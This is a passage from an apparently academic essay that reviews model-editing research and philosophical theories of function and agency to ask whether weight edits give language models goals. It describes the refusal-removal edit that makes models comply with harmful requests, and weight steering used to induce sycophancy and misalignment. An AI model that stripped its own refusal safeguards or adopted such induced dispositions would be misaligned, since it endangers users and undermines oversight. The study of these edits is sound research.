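where p is the rate at which the replies express the personality under the opposing prompt. This formula doesn't measure whether the edited trait persists. If p is the rate for the edited trait, a model that keeps it in 70% of its replies scores 1/0.2 = 5, and so does a model that gives way and shows it in only 30%. A model at 55% scores 20. A high score means that the replies are evenly balanced between the two traits, so the edited model's higher scores on most traits are weak evidence that the edit survived.

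In a second, more useful comparison, GPT-4o saw replies from the edited and unedited models, both given the contrary instruction, and picked the reply that showed the opposite trait more strongly. It picked the edited model's reply at most half the time for every trait. This suggests that the edit made the model somewhat less responsive to the instruction, but not that the edit outweighed the instruction.

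Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*. They prompted for one trait and edited toward another, which gives six pairings of neurotic, extraverted and agreeable. One of the methods they tried was MEND, which trains a second network to compute edits to the model's weights.

In Llama 2 7B Chat, a classifier found the intended trait in 97% and 94% of replies for the two pairings that aimed at extraversion, and in none of the replies for the other four. Testing only extraversion would have made the edits look very successful. But after the MEND edits, GPT-4 rated the intended trait as slightly weaker on average than before, and the model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from about 46% to 40%. These results suggest that the edits may have damaged the model in a way that made the classifier label almost every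 reply extraverted, rather than creating a disposition that overrides instructions.

Ju and colleagues' own method did better. At every layer and for every new token, it pushed the activations until a classifier trained on them detected the intended trait. It succeeded 44% of the time on average across the six pairings in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it turned agreeable replies into neurotic ones 45% of the time, but did the reverse only 2% of the time. Since the method computes a new push at each step, an editor couldn't store it as a fixed bias. Its partial success shows that a change inside a model can sometimes override the prompt, but not that a vector folded into the weights would.

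Instructions can also change the effect of the removal edit. Arditi and colleagues found that their edited Llama 2 models complied with far fewer harmful requests when given the models' standard safety instructions, but the instructions made little difference to edited Qwen models. The same edit can therefore remove a default tendency to refuse in one model family and something closer to the whole capacity to refuse in another.

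### Related judgments and inferences

Suppose an editor changes a model's judgment so that it approves of lying to spare someone's feelings. If the new judgment functions as the old one did, the model should also conclude that a host who praised a bad singer's performance did nothing wrong. *CounterMoral* tested only paraphrases, not consequences of this kind. Factual edits provide clearer evidence because their consequences are easy to check.

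He and colleagues used questions that require two facts, such as which country the world's tallest building is in. The model has to work out that the building is the Burj Khalifa, and then that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. The answer should change to France if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, or to Spain if an edit instead places the Burj Khalifa there.

They edited GPT-J at layer 5 and tested each fact separately as well as together.

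| Edited fact | First fact correct | Second fact correct | Combined question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| Second | 74.9% | 79.7% | 3.9% |

If the model combined the facts reliably and its errors on them were independent, it would get about 84% of the combined questions right in the first row (0.925 × 0.908) and about 60% in the second. The actual figures are far lower. The unedited model was not very good at these questions either, but the edits made it worse.

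Part of the problem is that the model tends to find the first fact in its early layers and the second in later ones. By the time it has identified the Burj Khalifa, it may already have passed layer 5, where the editor stored the new location. An edit at layer 20 raised the score for changes to the second fact from 3.9% to 10%, but lowered the score for changes to the first from 28.3% to 3.3%.

The model also tended to give the inserted answer too soon, answering "Eiffel Tower" when asked for the country. In one count, it answered 121 combined questions correctly before any edit and 85 after edits to the first fact at layer 5. When He and colleagues ignored the inserted answer and checked what the model would have output next, the count returned to 121. In many cases, then, the model had a correct conclusion available, but the edit made it give the inserted answer instead.

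Copying the edit into six layers raised the average score on combined questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the model still preferred the original answer for only 17% of similar subjects, down from 76.3%, and its text became repetitive. This is a poor way to pass the inference test, because much of the new behaviour also appears for subjects the edit wasn't meant to change.

All these figures come from prompts that made the model answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning might do much better, because it could first name the building and then answer a separate question about it. Testers should therefore try prompts with and without written reasoning. If the edited judgment affects conclusions only when the model states it, the model is relying on the written statement and has not integrated the judgment into its internal processing.

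Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for wider changes in moral judgment. They assembled 1,001 scenarios from existing collections. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate their own part. They used ROME and other methods to change a model's response to one scenario, then measured how often it gave the accepted answer to others. A single edit could raise or lower this moral accuracy across several collections. Ordinary abilities hardly changed. After harmful ROME edits, for example, Llama 3 8B's score on yes-or-no knowledge questions fell from 62.2% to 61.8%.

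A broad shift doesn't require any inference, so it need not conflict with the result for combined facts, where edits had too little effect on related answers. The scenarios resemble each other in form, so their keys may overlap with the edited one and receive part of the change. The model might also come to prefer one answer label, such as "A" over "B". Since the collections balance the correct answers, a model that started at 80% and came to always choose "A" would fall to about 50%, which would look like a moral decline.

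Checking which judgments changed would help distinguish these explanations. An edit that makes a model approve of a kind lie should affect its judgments about flattery more than those about theft. If both change equally, leakage is the better explanation. Total accuracy can't show this difference. Moreover, the models in this study only answered questions about what they would do and had no setting in which to act.

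The most ambitious edit aimed to give a model an expert's whole way of judging. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used scores from nine experts for business proposals based on patents. They edited Llama 3.1 8B to try to make it score proposals as a particular expert would, using AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that restricts the change to protect other knowledge. The model's scores matched the expert's exactly in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.9% without editing. The share of scores off by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%.

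Accuracy improved unevenly. It rose from 18% to 45% at best for technical validity and from 20% to 41% for market size, but only from 1% to 7% for innovativeness and from 12% to 13% for competitive advantage. According to Lin and colleagues, the first two depend more on the proposal's content, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgments.

When Lin and colleagues added the experts' stated criteria to the material for the edit, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. It should have risen if the edit had given the model an expert's standards. The edits seem mostly to have adjusted the model's scores toward each expert's usual range. The experts were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, so even a perfect copy of an expert would often have failed to match the expert's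 scores.

### Other means to the same outcome

Nobody appears to have run the obstacle test on a language model with edited weights. The closest evidence comes from small game-playing networks, but in those experiments researchers changed activations while the network ran, not weights.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was.

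About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 rows and 16 columns, or 32,768 numbers in total. In eleven of the grids, the high values followed the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues set a single number in one of these eleven grids to 5.5, at a place where there was no cheese. The network often went to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and tried to send the network to each square in turn. For each square, they averaged the probabilities of the correct steps on the direct path, using the geometric mean. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average per-step probability was 0.647 when they changed one grid and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would have only about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path without a detour, though it could take a detour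 and still arrive.

The control was also partial in other ways. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach, and placing real cheese on a square worked better than changing the activations. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found.

Later work found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent called DRC, which had learned from rewards, with no planning procedure built in. The researchers searched its activations for concepts useful for planning, and found that the agent used them to form plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions. When they changed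 these plans, the agent's behaviour changed. Its method resembled a search that works forward and backward at the same time. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time.

Redirecting a planner is stronger evidence of a goal than changing an answer, because the edit specifies less of the resulting behavior. To make GPT-2 XL call cheating resourceful, the editor supplies the word "resourceful" or something close to it. In the maze, the researchers supplied only a location, and the network produced the moves, which had to differ from maze to maze because the walls were in different places. Changing one number therefore led to many different sequences of moves that ended in roughly the same place. The easiest way to predict them all is from where the network is heading.

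This also makes a simple fault a less likely explanation. Damage can easily make a network turn left too often, but it would be a strange coincidence if damage made it turn left in one maze and right in another, each time toward a location the researchers had picked beforehand. They didn't close a corridor while the network was on its way, which would be the strictest form of the obstacle test, but using mazes with different walls comes close.

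An editor could not make the maze change permanent the way they could with a language model's steering vector. The network's convolutional layers apply the same weights and biases at every position in a grid, so a bias can't change just one location. The editor would have to add a new component that stores the value for that position. More importantly, an edit can redirect a search only if the model searches for an outcome and represents it somewhere the edit can reach. The maze network seems to meet this condition, at least in part. It is an open question whether chat models do when they give advice.

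### The three edited models

The wording test gives a clear result for the removal edit, but counting refusals can't replace the inference test. To find out whether the edit removed only the refusal response or also the recognition of harm, a tester would have to ask the edited model whether the requests it now answers are harmful. A study of investment decisions by abliterated models does at least cover a task unrelated to refusal.

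In the rewrite case, the edited model's judgments would probably be inconsistent. A model edited to approve of kind lies would approve when the question resembles the edited sentence, and condemn the same lie when it is described differently. The old judgment may also remain a likely answer. In He and colleagues' experiments, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely words in 46% of cases after the edit. A person who answered this inconsistently would seem confused or seem to have misunderstood the question, and few people would say their values had changed. A broader key, such as "I", can spread the change over more inputs, but so far the evidence for such edits concerns style more than judgment.

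The added-vector case is the least predictable, since the same vector can help one response and hinder another. For the shop adviser, the obstacle test would be the most informative and easy to run. The tester could give the edited model a shop with no expensive products, a customer with a fixed budget, or a manager who forbids recommending anything above a certain price. The model could still get the customer to spend through warranties, accessories and repeat visits. The tester should also give these situations to the copy that learned the behaviour through training, and to the original model with a prompt that tells it to maximise spending. If the prompted model finds the other ways to make money and the edited one doesn't, the host model has the necessary ability, but the edit hasn't directed it at getting the customer to spend.

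## Judging the edit by selection history

Suppose the edited shop adviser did well on every test and recommended warranties and accessories whenever the expensive product was out of stock. On a historical account, whether it has the goal of getting customers to spend would still depend on how it came to behave that way.

### Selected effects

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula for functions, which he meant to cover both tools and the parts of living things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the function of X is Z if and only if

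1. Z is a consequence of X being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

The heart's pumping meets both conditions. Its thumping meets only the first, since no animal has a heart because hearts thump.

Both of Wright's conditions cause trouble. A heart that has stopped doesn't pump, so by the first condition it has no function and can't malfunction. The second condition counts too many effects as functions, as Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 with the example of a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, so the leak is still there because of what it does, but poisoning people is not its function. Wright later accepted a similar counterexample, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go. Wright then required the effect to be good in some way, which in biology means that it helps the organism survive or reproduce.

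In their selected-effects theory, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead dropped the first condition and replaced the vague "because" with selection. In Neander's 1991 definition, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped their owners reproduce and led natural selection to favour the genes for it. A stopped heart keeps its function because the definition refers to what earlier hearts did. No process of selection produced the leak, so it has no function.

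The theory also needs a rule for how much of the past counts. An emu's wings descend from limbs once selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. "Modern history" versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection doesn't require copying, only a process that keeps some items and loses others. This version suits AI models better than Neander's, since a training run has no offspring but does keep some weights as they are and change others.

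### Learning from feedback

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) answers the gas-hose objection by listing three processes instead of seeking a single formula. An outcome counts as stabilised if natural selection favoured systems that produce it, if learning from feedback led the system to produce it, or if it helped an organism stay alive. A hose has no descendants, doesn't learn and is not an organism. Shea argues that these processes belong together because in nature they tend to occur with robust behaviour, which reaches the same outcome from different starting points and in different conditions. The system's history then explains why it produces the outcome, and its inner workings explain how it does so.

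Learning can give a habit a function that evolution did not. If an experimenter awards points for pressing the F key whenever a certain picture appears, a volunteer soon presses it reliably, and the habit exists because it earns points. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. On Shea's account, this habit has a function even though it does nothing for the rat's survival.

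A short history can be enough to set a standard for success and failure. Shea imagines that an earthquake in a workshop happens to assemble a robot, which always rolls to the same point on the bench. A random disturbance then makes it roll to a different point. Nothing about the robot settles whether it is now failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. But if there was a power source at the first point and the robot had already recharged there, it is failing, because reaching that point is part of why it is still running. Similarly, training gave an edited model standards before the edit, so a change in its behaviour can be a failure by those standards.

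Some philosophers prefer to base functions on future benefits, which would allow an edit to have a function from the start. Shea rejects this for two reasons. Almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. And a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

Butlin takes over the idea that learning can give functions, and lists five elements that a process of selection or learning needs. Applied to training a chat model to refuse harmful requests, they are:

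1. An entity with features that can persist or change. Here it is the model, and the features are its weights.
2. An environment, which here includes the people or programs that score the replies.
3. Inputs from the environment, such as requests.
4. Outputs that affect the environment, such as replies. The entity's features determine which output follows which input.
5. Feedback from the environment that determines which features persist, such as the scores.

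In evolution, the entity is a population, and the feedback is the number of offspring each organism has. If such a process stabilises a feature because of an effect it has, producing that effect is the feature's function. Even simple systems can therefore have parts with functions. Every spam filter does, because its training kept the weights that sorted messages correctly.

### Butlin's conditions for a goal

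Butlin argues that Fred Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak to establish that a system has goals. He illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and partly because of this correlation, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action. But the image classifier AlexNet meets the same conditions, since a pattern inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and it learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. Butlin thinks that AlexNet pursues nothing.

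The missing ingredient is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. On Butlin's view, a system is an agent if and only if

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning, and
2. that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes.

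All agents have goals in this sense, and nothing else does.

One of his examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the score. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state.

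Suppose a sales program learns in this way. At the start of a conversation it can push the expensive product, which ends the conversation and earns 3 points. It can also ask what the customer needs, which earns nothing but allows a better offer that earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by the whole error. The first time it makes the better offer, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for that offer becomes 10. The next time it asks the question, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for asking becomes 9. The estimate for pushing the product can never exceed 3, so the program will ask the question, even though asking has never itself earned a point.

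Some related systems don't qualify. A program that only has to find which of several slot machines pays best may learn from rewards, but its choices don't change what it faces next. A robot programmed to cross a particular maze chooses its moves based on where they lead, but it hasn't learned to do this.

Engineers often train a system and then freeze it, so it can no longer learn. Butlin still counts a frozen system as an agent, because an output is an action in virtue of the process that led to it, and freezing doesn't change that process. A system becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one afterwards, so an edit to a frozen model can be an edit to an agent.

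Suppose someone records what the sales program does in every state and trains a second program, a supervised mimic, to copy it by comparing each of its outputs with the recorded one. The mimic also asks what the customer needs, but its training never used information about what the question leads to. That information only shaped the recorded data. Butlin therefore argues that the mimic has no goals, even though it behaves exactly like a program that does.

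This has a surprising consequence for the two shop advisers. The first engineer trained a copy of the model on sample conversations, which makes that copy a mimic of whoever produced them. Applied to ways of making such an adviser, the account gives these verdicts:

| Origin of the sales push | Function from selection | Goal of getting customers to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for sales over whole conversations | yes | yes |
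| Training on sample conversations | yes | no |
| Weight edit | not at first | no |

On Butlin's account, neither the trained copy nor the edited one has the goal, at least not from these changes. Many people would say that the trained copy has it and wonder only about the edited one. The two do differ in function, because feedback stabilised the sales push only in the trained copy.

Butlin argues least for the requirement that excludes edited goals. He reports an objection from Daniel Dennett, who asked why design or evolution could not also set up the link between an inner state and behaviour. Butlin replies that thermostats and some plants would then count as agents, but calls this reply unsatisfying. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, then grants Dretske the requirement without fully defending it. Someone who thinks an editor can give a model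 a goal will want to press Dennett's question. Butlin's account is also about a minimal kind of goal. He does not mean it to cover what a person has in mind when acting, or the difference between purposeful and habitual behaviour in animals.

History can also change how we describe a successful edit. Mini and colleagues sent the maze network to places without cheese by changing a signal that it had learned to use for reaching cheese. The network seemed to have a new goal, but on a historical account it is more natural to say that it still had its old goal and had false information about where the cheese was.

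### Pretraining and later rewards

Butlin also denies goals to language models that have only had pretraining. In pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect which text it sees next, so it can't learn to exploit such effects. When the finished model is used, it does receive each new word it produces as input, which can make it look like an agent planning a paragraph. Even if it learned to look ahead at possible continuations, it would still not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

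This argument seems right, but it covers few of the models people now use, because developers usually go on to fine-tune a model, often with rewards. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with rewards based on human judgments of its replies, but gives no verdict on it.

The verdict depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, the model's earlier words become input for its later ones, and a score for the finished reply rewards the early words for what they led to. Butlin accepts a similar method, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency. It averages the total reward that followed each action. But if the whole reply is one output and the next request is unrelated, the model is like the program with the slot machines. Butlin's remarks support both readings. He treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system, but considers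 one word at a time when he explains why pretraining gives no goals.

Training on longer tasks removes the doubt. When developers reward a model for fixing a program, it runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, so its outputs plainly affect its inputs. The same is true when they reward it for the outcome of an entire conversation with a customer. On Butlin's account, a model trained this way has goals, regardless of its pretraining.

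Judged by selection history, an edited model may already have had goals before the edit. The edit does not remove those goals or make the new tendency one of them. Butlin notes that not all of an agent's outputs are actions. If rewards trained a shop's AI adviser to leave customers satisfied and an edit makes it push expensive products, its goal is still to satisfy customers, and the edit makes it worse at this.

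### Refusal after the removal edit

The removal edit could be like damaging a heart, which makes it malfunction, or like removing an appendix, which leaves no appendix to malfunction.

The edit, W′ = W − r rᵀW, can be described as removing an organ or as damaging one. The formula splits the original matrix W into r rᵀW, which writes the refusal direction, and the remainder, W′. If r rᵀW is an organ, the editor has removed it. But fine-tuning adjusted the weights of the matrix together, and the split appears only once researchers have worked out r. The matrix is also still there and still performs most of its functions, so damage is the better description.

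A part can change a great deal and still keep its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a method that Neander and Alexander Rosenberg proposed for deciding when this happens. Their method traces the part's line of descent, divides it wherever selection for an effect starts or stops, and checks whether there was such selection in the segment that contains the part. For a weight matrix, the line consists of all the versions that training produced, and selection for refusing harmful requests began with fine-tuning. Under a strict reading of the method, every model would lose this function as soon as its training ended, whether or not it was edited. It seems better to say, in line with Butlin's view of frozen systems, that a function lasts until a later process selects for something else. The edit doesn't select for anything, so the edited matrices still have the function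 of helping the model refuse, even though they can no longer perform it.

Later layers may still contain machinery that turns the refusal direction into an apology, but it no longer receives any input. It is like a working bell in a fire alarm that is broken because someone cut the wire. Shea avoids such questions about parts by assigning functions to the outputs of whole systems, and he notes that a system can have a function it can no longer perform. On his account, the edited model as a whole malfunctions, provided its refusals were robust enough to count as a function.

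When the edited model answers a harmful request, it uses abilities that training selected for answering harmless ones, so the edit adds no new function or goal. If the model learned to refuse through rewards, the edited model is worse at achieving its old goal, because the raters would have marked it down for complying.

This diagnosis can stop applying after further training. If the owner keeps training the edited model and rewards it for complying with everything, recent selection favours compliance, and whatever is left of the refusal machinery is vestigial, like an emu's wings, rather than broken. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, training brought refusal back through a different mechanism. On a selected-effects account, that mechanism has its own function of refusing.

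### Inserted dispositions

In the rewrite case, too, something fails to do its job. Training gave an MLP block the function of responding to the description of a kind lie with the associations that it learned. After the edit it responds with something else, and as Youssef and colleagues found with edited facts, the old association is often still there underneath. The new association resembles a fresh mutation in a gene. It may turn out to be useful, but selection didn't put it there, so at first it has no function. (The search that finds the new value may count as a small amount of selection, which would weaken this conclusion.)

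A folded-in steering vector is harder to judge, because it stops nothing from working. If the layer already had a bias, training set its value, so the editor has changed a part that had a function. If the layer had none, the editor has added a part with no selection history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes a similar case. A man has a heart attack, and at that moment a chance double of him appears, clutching its chest in the same way. The man's heart is malfunctioning, but the double's is not, because nothing ever selected it for pumping blood. By the same reasoning, a vector in an old bias could be a fault while the same vector in a new bias is not, although both models give exactly the same replies. This difference seems unlikely to matter, which is a reason to look at the behaviour of the whole model, as Shea does, and ask whether its advice still does what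 training selected it for.

Further training can give an inserted disposition a function, but only if the disposition persists because of its effects. Surviving training is not enough, since the removal edit survived even in models that went back to refusing. Suppose the shop trains the edited adviser with rewards for sales. If this training leaves the vector in place because it raises sales, and would have weakened the vector if it had lowered sales, the push has acquired the function of raising sales. Shea's examples suggest that this could happen quickly, since some animals learn from a single experience. For the push to serve a goal in Butlin's sense, the rewards must also depend on how whole conversations turn out.

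Ordinary use involves much less selection, because a frozen model keeps the same weights whether or not customers buy. But the people who run it respond to the results. If the shop tries ten edited versions and keeps the one that sells the most, that version is still in use because of its effect on sales. This may count as selection by Garson's standard, although the shop's intentions would probably be enough to give the version a function anyway.

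### Replies to Swampman

If an inserted disposition has no function or goal at first, edited models raise the same objection to historical accounts as Swampman does. Defenders of these accounts have several replies, but some work better than others for real software.

One reply is to accept that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, as Butlin does. Millikan and Neander took a similar view of his beliefs and desires in 1996. The conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* tries to make this easier to accept. Swampman's brain happens to match his surroundings, so we can explain his success by that match and talk as if he expected to find his mother behind a door. This would only be a convenient way of talking, because if his brain matched something other than his surroundings, nothing would make that a mistake.

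Accepting the verdict can have troubling moral implications. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau recalls a challenge from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen. If Swamppeople have no beliefs or desires, they can't make plans or form relationships. Would it then be all right to kill them painlessly and eat them, as most people think it is with cows? Papineau agreed that doing so would clearly be wrong.

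This consequence is much easier to accept for an edited model, because the host keeps everything its training gave it and only the one new tendency lacks a history. We can still predict what the shop adviser will do by treating it as if it wanted sales. But if the adviser finds new ways to make customers spend as reliably as a model that learned to do so from rewards, a tester will care about that ability, even though it does not count as a goal on this reply.

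Papineau prefers to set Swampman aside because it is imaginary. Chemists say that water is H₂O, and we don't refute them by imagining a world where some other liquid is clear, tasteless and drinkable, because their claim is about what the liquid in our rivers is made of. In the same way, he argues, beliefs and desires are in fact states with a selection history, and we can't show otherwise by imagining a creature without one. He adds that real cases would be "a real threat". A theory can dismiss a few exceptions for simplicity, as chemists might with rare heavy water, but not a great many.

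This reply doesn't protect the theory from edited models, because they are real. They threaten it if an inserted disposition ever does what we expect of a desire. The evidence that one does is weak so far, since rank-one edits often fail the wording test and no one has yet run the obstacle test. An edit that passed all the tests would be the kind of counterexample that Papineau says would count, and if editing became a routine way of making models pursue things, there would be too many such counterexamples to dismiss.

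Papineau also discusses a case closer to a weight edit. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined patients who receive silicon implants that restore their ability to form certain beliefs. No patient would complain that the implant lacked the right evolutionary history. A defender can reply that the implant does have a history of a sort, because a technician designed it, and the technician's own beliefs and desires have selection histories. The critics therefore changed the story so that the implant forms by chance overnight and a surgeon uses it by accident. Weight edits are designed, like the first implant, so a defender can give the same reply about them, but it relies on what the editor intended.

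*Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau 2022) responds to an objection by Peter Schulte. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a selection history doesn't seem to explain present behaviour in the same way, since Swampman behaves identically without one. Papineau argues that history is what makes representing systems a single natural kind. He concedes, however, that it may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, which matters a great deal to someone who has to predict how an edited model will behave.

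Lalor tries to satisfy both sides by saying that the right history can begin almost at once. Suppose a fly is buzzing around Swampman when he appears, and he starts to wave it away. He would soon stop if there were no fly, but seeing it keeps him going, and this feedback is one reason the inner state guiding his hand continues. Lalor argues that this is enough for the state to be about the fly. On this view, Swampman acquires Davidson's thoughts one by one, as he deals with the things they concern, rather than all at once.

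This answer would be attractive for a model that kept learning while people used it, but it doesn't work for a frozen one. When a customer says yes, the words enter the conversation and affect the next reply, but the vector in the bias stays the same whether the customer says yes or no. Feedback may explain why a plan within the conversation continues, but not why the edit persists.

Peters (2014) replies with an argument from real organisms in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. Some creature in evolution was the first to have an inner state that represented something. Suppose the state arose by chance mutation, responded to a certain danger and made the creature avoid it, and that its offspring inherited the state. On a selected-effects theory, the state represents the danger in the offspring but not in the parent, although both behave in the same way. Every kind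 of representation must have had such a first creature, so Peters concludes that the world has contained many creatures like Swampman and that Papineau can't set them aside. The argument holds even if evolution is gradual, because the first state of a kind may have differed only slightly from the one before.

The argument also applies to functions, where it is less damaging. If a mutation happens to help the first animal that has it, we can call that luck and say the trait acquires a function once it spreads because it helps. The same answer is harder to accept for a belief or a desire.

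An edited model is more like the first mutant than like Swampman, because it has one new trait in a system that otherwise has a normal history. It also makes the problem sharper, because copies of a model file are identical, while a parent and its offspring differ in many small ways. Suppose an editor removes a model's refusal direction and posts the file online, and thousands of people copy it because it never refuses. The copies exist because earlier copies complied, which looks like selection for compliance. The editor's original file has no such history. On a strict selected-effects theory, complying could then be a function of the copies but not of the original, although they contain the same numbers. A defender of the theory can accept this, but would have to admit that functions of this kind don't help predict what either file will do.

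### What training selects for

All these verdicts assume that training counts as selection. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a strong version of that assumption. They ask whether a model that has learned only from text can have internal states about things like dogs and rainstorms. Such a state must carry information about the thing, and training must have selected it for doing so. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Developers fine-tune chat models to be factually accurate, and accuracy depends on how the world is, so states that help a model give true answers persist because of the information they carry about the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the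 board because that improves its predictions.

Several critics doubt that this selection connects a model to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) identifies the difficulty as whether a model's functions concern particular things in the world, and not just words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, points out that historical theories became credible as accounts of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for acceptable language, and any connection to the world comes from the human raters.

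*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the most direct challenge, arguing that language models have serious and neglected difficulties in meeting the requirement of a selection history. On its account, the internal states of a model that has only been pretrained represent which words tend to occur together, and fine-tuning redirects those states toward human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings. The paper also argues that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand things.

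Even this challenge is compatible with the view that training selects. The dispute is over what training selects for, and whether an edit damages or improves a model can depend on the answer. Suppose a country moves its capital after a model's training has ended, and an editor uses ROME to insert the new one. The edit has broken the old association if its function was to match the pretraining texts. But if its function was to give true answers, the edited model now performs that function better, although nothing selected the new association.

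Human beliefs give a third standard, which agrees with the truth in this case but not always. Suppose an editor inserts a true fact that nearly all raters would reject. The edit makes the model better by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard and worse by the ICML paper's. Moral judgments are harder, because people disagree about whether there are moral facts for training to select for. If there are none, the only standard left is what people write and approve of. An edit that makes a model accept kind lies is then a fault if most raters condemned such lies, but not if they approved of them.

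## Finding how much selection an edit already contains

Most edits to a model's weights already contain some selection, though the amount varies. Editors work with numbers that training produced, they often try several versions and keep the best, and some use an optimiser to find the vector. The selected-effects argument that an inserted disposition has no function at first therefore fits few real edits, because it assumes that selection never acted on the disposition, as with a random mutation.

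### From random noise to trained vectors

At the bottom of the scale, an engineer adds random noise to a model's weights and keeps the result, whatever it does. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied changes of this kind:

θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ε is random noise, and σ is a small number that sets the size of the change. In large pretrained models, a substantial share of the changes made the model better at some task, though usually worse at others. In models without pretraining, the method achieved almost nothing. On a historical account of function, the noise has no function even when it helps, but its effects depend heavily on the selection that shaped the model it is added to.

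Training does more to shape a vector computed from activations, such as the refusal direction, because the activations come from weights that training kept. But selection never acted on the vector itself. Similarly, a plaster cast of a heart gets its shape from natural selection, but it doesn't have the function of pumping blood.

Engineers seldom use the first vector they compute. Arditi and colleagues calculated a candidate refusal direction at many layers and several token positions and kept the one that worked best in tests, so the edit that removes refusal already contains some selection. Gan and Isola used much more selection. They made up to 5,000 random variants of a model, scored each on a small set of examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. In most comparisons this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although the models trained with reinforcement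 learning gave only one answer each. The single best variant did much worse than the 50 together.

### Adding and subtracting trained weights

An editor can also start from the weights of models that someone has already trained. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

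Adding τ to the original weights simply gives back the fine-tuned model, so that sum is a way of copying. Other sums give models that nobody has trained. Adding several task vectors can produce a model that is good at several tasks, and subtracting one pushes the model away from a task. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, a 2025 theory paper, also gives a formula for analogies:

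τ(new) = τ(A) + (τ(B) − τ(C))

If a developer has task vectors for summarising English court rulings (A), French news (B) and English news (C), the formula gives a vector for summarising French court rulings. Ilharco and colleagues found that combinations like this can improve performance on the fourth task without using any data from that task.

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use the same idea to change a model's character. In contrastive weight steering, they fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If the copies end up with weights θ₊ and θ₋, then

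w = θ₊ − θ₋ and θ′ = θ + αw

where α sets the strength. Take a model with just two weights, (1, 1). Training one copy to flatter users gives (1.5, 1.4), and training the other to be blunt gives (0.8, 1.4). Both runs raised the second weight by the same amount, perhaps because both taught the model the format of the questions, so this change cancels out. The direction w is (0.7, 0), and with α = 1 the steered model has the weights (1.7, 1).

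Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and also to make models misaligned. It often generalised further than activation steering, controlling behaviour in unfamiliar situations before it harmed the model's general abilities. When fine-tuning for a specific task had made a model more sycophantic or too willing to answer harmful requests, the method partly reversed this and kept the gains on the task. Such an edit should therefore do better on the wording test than an ordinary steering vector.

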